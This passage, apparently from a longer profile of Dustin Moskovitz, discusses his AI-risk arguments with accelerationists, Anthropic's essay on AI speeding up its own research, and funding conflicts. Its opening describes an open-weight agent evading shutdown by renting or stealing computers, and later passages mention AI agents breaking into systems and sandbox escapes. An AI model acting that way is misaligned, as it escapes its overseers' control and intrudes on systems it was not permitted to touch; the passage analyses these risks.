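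If that is what he meant, he was right about the difference, but "can't be shut off" would be too strong. A large model needs expensive hardware, and its owner can unplug it, but the owner would have to notice first, and somebody would then have to find every other copy. An agent that could rent or steal computers faster than people found them would be very hard to stop. The OpenAI agents showed that AI can break into systems it isn't supposed to touch, which is one of the skills such an agent would need, but not that AI can keep itself running for long without a company's servers.

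Zuckerberg's argument about scrutiny helps somewhat here, because outsiders can study Kimi's weights for signs of bad behavior, which they can't do with OpenAI's best models. But if they find something, they can't repair the copies that other people already have. The independence from companies that he argues for makes the problem worse, since no company can take the model away from a rogue agent any more than from a hospital. Astral Codex Ten considered the risk of an open-weight model taking over to be limited and was more concerned about people deliberately misusing one, the danger Moskovitz had put first in 2023.

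## His arguments with accelerationists and other critics

Moskovitz's opponents on AI disagree with one another. Accelerationists think AI will be powerful and want it as soon as possible. Sceptics think the labs exaggerate what it can do. Other critics think funding explains the warnings about AI risk.

### Accelerationists

The best-known accelerationist is Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm, a16z, invests in AI companies. In a 2023 manifesto, he invoked "effective accelerationism" (e/acc), an online movement for faster technological progress. He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder. His list of "enemies" included risk management, Vice reported.

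No argument about AI has turned up between Moskovitz and Andreessen or any e/acc account. In November 2025 Moskovitz posted about companies Andreessen had backed, but his subject was consumer finance.

Anyone who wants a slowdown still has to answer the manifesto. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, generously, that advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths. A year's delay would then mean 30 million preventable deaths, or about 0.4% of everyone alive. Counting only people alive today, the delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points. Someone who puts the danger at 10% could easily believe a delay would do that, but someone who thinks there is no danger could not.

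Andreessen seems to be close to the second view. In March 2024 he argued on X with Vinod Khosla, an investor who supported OpenAI, accusing him of "lobbying to ban open source". Fortune (2024) quotes Andreessen as saying that every important new technology is "greeted by a ginned-up moral panic". In the terms Moskovitz used in September 2026, this is an expression of disbelief rather than a rebuttal.

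Moskovitz has fought with Elon Musk, but the fights on record are about politics and Tesla rather than AI. In November 2023 Musk endorsed an antisemitic post on X as the "actual truth". Moskovitz wrote on Threads, "I call on Elon Musk to resign", and later added "(from everything)", according to Autoblog (2023). In April 2024 he called Tesla the next Enron, after the energy company brought down by an accounting scandal, and accused it of misleading customers about its self-driving software and the range of its cars. Musk answered with insults and did not address the allegations, Business Insider reported. Musk is also an awkward example of an accelerationist, since he signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development.

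The closest thing to a real exchange with accelerationists is Moskovitz's Stratechery interview with Ben Thompson. Thompson isn't an accelerationist, and said AI might take off much sooner than he expected, but he put several accelerationist arguments to Moskovitz.

He suggested that companies might do best to "YOLO it" by handing customer service to a bot that gets 10% of cases wrong, then improving it faster than a cautious competitor could. Moskovitz replied that mistakes in business software are expensive. He would give the bot the easiest half of the requests and check the results within the hour, which he thought would still be fast. Starting with easy requests works because a company can spot a bad refund quickly and limit the damage. With frontier models, he fears a mistake that nobody can correct, and there is no obvious way to start with the easy half.

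Thompson also thought the previous administration had trusted AI safety advocates too much and damaged relations with China. He compared its policy to a bullet that America could fire only once, and asked what would happen if powerful AI was still 10, 20 or 30 years away. Moskovitz answered that he expected powerful AI soon and thought the chip restrictions would matter. Their disagreement depends almost entirely on when powerful AI arrives.

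Finally, Thompson found it plausible that competing AIs would keep each other in check. Moskovitz expects many AIs too, and complained that people wrongly accuse effective altruists of wanting one government AI to suppress all the others. He didn't say whether competing AIs would restrain each other. They might if each could defend itself, but they would be less help against somebody with an engineered pathogen, because the defenders would have to stop every attempt.

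### "When AI builds itself"

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic published an essay about how far AI had come in doing AI research. About three days later, Moskovitz replied on Bluesky to someone who apparently thought Anthropic had claimed that recursive self-improvement was under way. He objected that the company had not claimed this, and asked whether the person had read the essay.

He was right about the text. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark define recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. They write that "we are not there yet" and that it is not inevitable. They describe three possible futures. Progress could stall, which they think is unlikely. AI could do most of the work while people choose the research directions and judge the results, which is the future they think the evidence points to.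 Or AI could take over the whole process. Turing Post, a newsletter about AI, read the essay the same way he did.

Still, it is easy to see where the sceptic got the idea. The title suggests it, and Favaro and Clark also write that AI is "already accelerating the development of AI systems". A month earlier, Anthropic had reported signs of AI speeding up AI research, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explained that this process is called recursive self-improvement. Under that looser definition, it had started. Tom's Hardware wrote that Anthropic was "teaching its AI to build itself".

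The definitions matter because people slow the process down. Suppose they still do a share *h* of the work at their old pace, while AI does the rest *s* times faster. By a rule called Amdahl's law, the whole process then speeds up by

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

If people still do 5% of the work, progress can never be more than 20 times faster, however fast the AI gets. If they do 20%, the limit is five times. Favaro and Clark say Anthropic has already run into this limit, since Claude writes code faster than people can review it. Removing people from the work would remove the limit, but also the most obvious chance for somebody to notice a problem and stop.

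A sceptic who had read the essay could have used it to make a stronger case. Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Favaro and Clark concede that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. They also report a test of research judgment. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction and asked Claude models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

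Other results are harder to dismiss. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable performance. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and $18,000 of computing. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment.

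*RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who saw "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in the essay. That seems about right. Moskovitz corrected a factual error, but he didn't address the question of exaggeration, and asking people whether they have read something rarely persuades them. He was also defending the work of people he knows. Favaro and Clark thank Holden Karnofsky, his former colleague at Open Philanthropy, among others, for feedback.

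### The money

Moskovitz told Stratechery that he sometimes couldn't tell whether opponents of AI safety believed their own rhetoric or were using it as "a tactic". Kevin Bass has a similar suspicion about the people Moskovitz funds.

In his post of 14 September 2026, Bass urged Congress to investigate what he called the "Anthropic Network". He began with METR, the group whose chart Moskovitz had shared. Anthropic's chief executive had proposed METR as an independent evaluator of the company's models, but Bass wrote, "The evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll." He said that METR's funders depend on Good Ventures, and that most of Good Ventures' portfolio is Anthropic stock, which grew from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months. He said the same money supports the Tarbell Center, which places articles about AI danger in publications such as TIME and The Verge. In his view,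 fear of AI creates demand for evaluators, and Anthropic's success funds both the articles and the evaluators.

That last sentence is wrong even on his own account, in which Anthropic doesn't pay METR, but a foundation with Anthropic shares pays organizations that do. Nobody has confirmed that Good Ventures holds the shares. Still, a milder version of the charge deserves an answer. If an evaluator's funders get billions of dollars more to give away when the company does well, the evaluator has a reason to avoid ruining the company, and that can affect its judgment even if everyone is honest.

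Bass is less convincing about where the alarm comes from. Open Philanthropy was funding work on AI risk years before Anthropic existed, so the shares can't have caused the alarm. His numbers also weaken his claim that the safety groups can't afford for Anthropic to fail. A stake that has grown fifteenfold could lose 90% of its value and still be worth $770 million, more than its original value.

The safety movement would also be a strange form of advertising for Anthropic. Rules that only a rich company can follow might protect Anthropic from smaller competitors, but the movement also asks for a slowdown at the frontier, which would hurt Anthropic directly. Bass presented Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had just resigned, as a product of the network, but two months later Coxon joined the protest outside Anthropic's headquarters. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan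 that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

No reply from Moskovitz to Bass has turned up, but he did answer a simpler version of the criticism from Thompson, who said that by giving effective altruists millions he was "enabling the whole lot of them". Moskovitz replied that there is no single effective altruist organization, and that this was "like saying you're giving Antifa money". He funds particular groups to do particular things. His reply is a reasonable defense against guilt by association, but it doesn't address the conflict of interest.

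An effective altruist has raised a different worry, that Asana biases Moskovitz's view of AI. The company built its AI features with help from Anthropic and OpenAI, so he might be inclined to see their models as useful colleagues. When Thompson asked whether Asana's need to adopt AI quickly conflicted with his safety work, Moskovitz said, "Superficially, yes." But AI could also hurt Asana, which charges for most of its software by the seat. Moskovitz agreed that customers who use AI well might need fewer employees, and his confidence in Asana's position was for "the next few years", so a critic could as easily accuse him of wanting a slowdown to protect his business.

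Neither accusation fits his posts well. In February 2026 he praised Anthropic for refusing advertising, as a loyal investor might. But in September he listed its coming share sale among the week's bad news, which an investor trying to protect the share price would not have done before the sale. In November he told the New York Times, in the article that Jacobine excerpted, that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing". Bass could reply that the network promotes warnings about AI, so criticism helps the company too. But if praise and criticism both support Bass's theory, nothing Moskovitz posts could count against it.

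### Did his tone change?

Too little of what Moskovitz wrote on X survives to show whether his tone sharpened after he left. The five recommendations on upcarta are friendly, as recommendations usually are, and none is about the dangers of AI. He called the television comedy *The Good Place* "an awesome show" and wrote of *Starship Troopers*, "book also v. good (and the movie is pretty faithful)".

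His posts haven't obviously become longer or shorter. "That's my favorite book" on X is four words, and his call on Threads for Musk to resign is seven. The old posts include nothing like the eight-post thread on productivity in 2025, but upcarta would have had no reason to keep such a thread.

Moskovitz was already joking about AI killing us on a podcast in August 2023. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum from 2024 or earlier, he apologized for some "gallows humor" that he had hoped would break the tension, and added, "It didn't work." He wrote at much greater length and more patiently on the forum than in his posts. He was talking there to people whose funding he had cut or might cut, and he apologized to them more than once. His surviving posts about Musk show no similar patience and contain no apologies.

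His recent jokes require more background knowledge. Anyone could follow his remarks about *The Good Place*, but "Kimi-thena" makes sense only to readers who know the Chinese models and that summer's OpenAI incident. His June 2026 post about regulation switching political sides was also for people who already follow the policy fight. His Good Ventures handle on Bluesky also suits an audience that cares about what the foundation funds. It is unknown whether he wrote this way about AI on X.

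He could be just as direct while he was running a public company. His attacks on Musk and Tesla all date from his time as Asana's chief executive, and Business Insider asked Asana to comment on the Enron post. NDTV's *Facebook Co-Founder Says Tesla, SpaceX Are "Scams" Elon Musk Got Away With* quotes another Threads post from those years, in which he suggested that if Musk had built his companies on "outward lies, rather than just self-deceptions", people should regard them as "scams he got away with". The job may have made him more careful about Anthropic and OpenAI, which Asana worked with, and he told Stratechery that being chief executive meant having to "put on this face day after day". Leaving also gave him more time to read and argue.

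The only change that dated posts clearly show is in how Moskovitz talks about Anthropic, which he praised in February 2026 and publicly worried about by September. He had left X long before then and the chief executive's job in mid-2025, so neither move explains the change. Events explain it better. The sandbox escapes happened between February and September. In September, OpenAI published worried blog posts over a weekend, and Coxon, in posts quoted in Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), warned people not to underestimate the technology. When Moskovitz made his joke about "AI Safety Week", Newton was writing that existential risk, once a fringe obsession, was suddenly all anyone was talking about.
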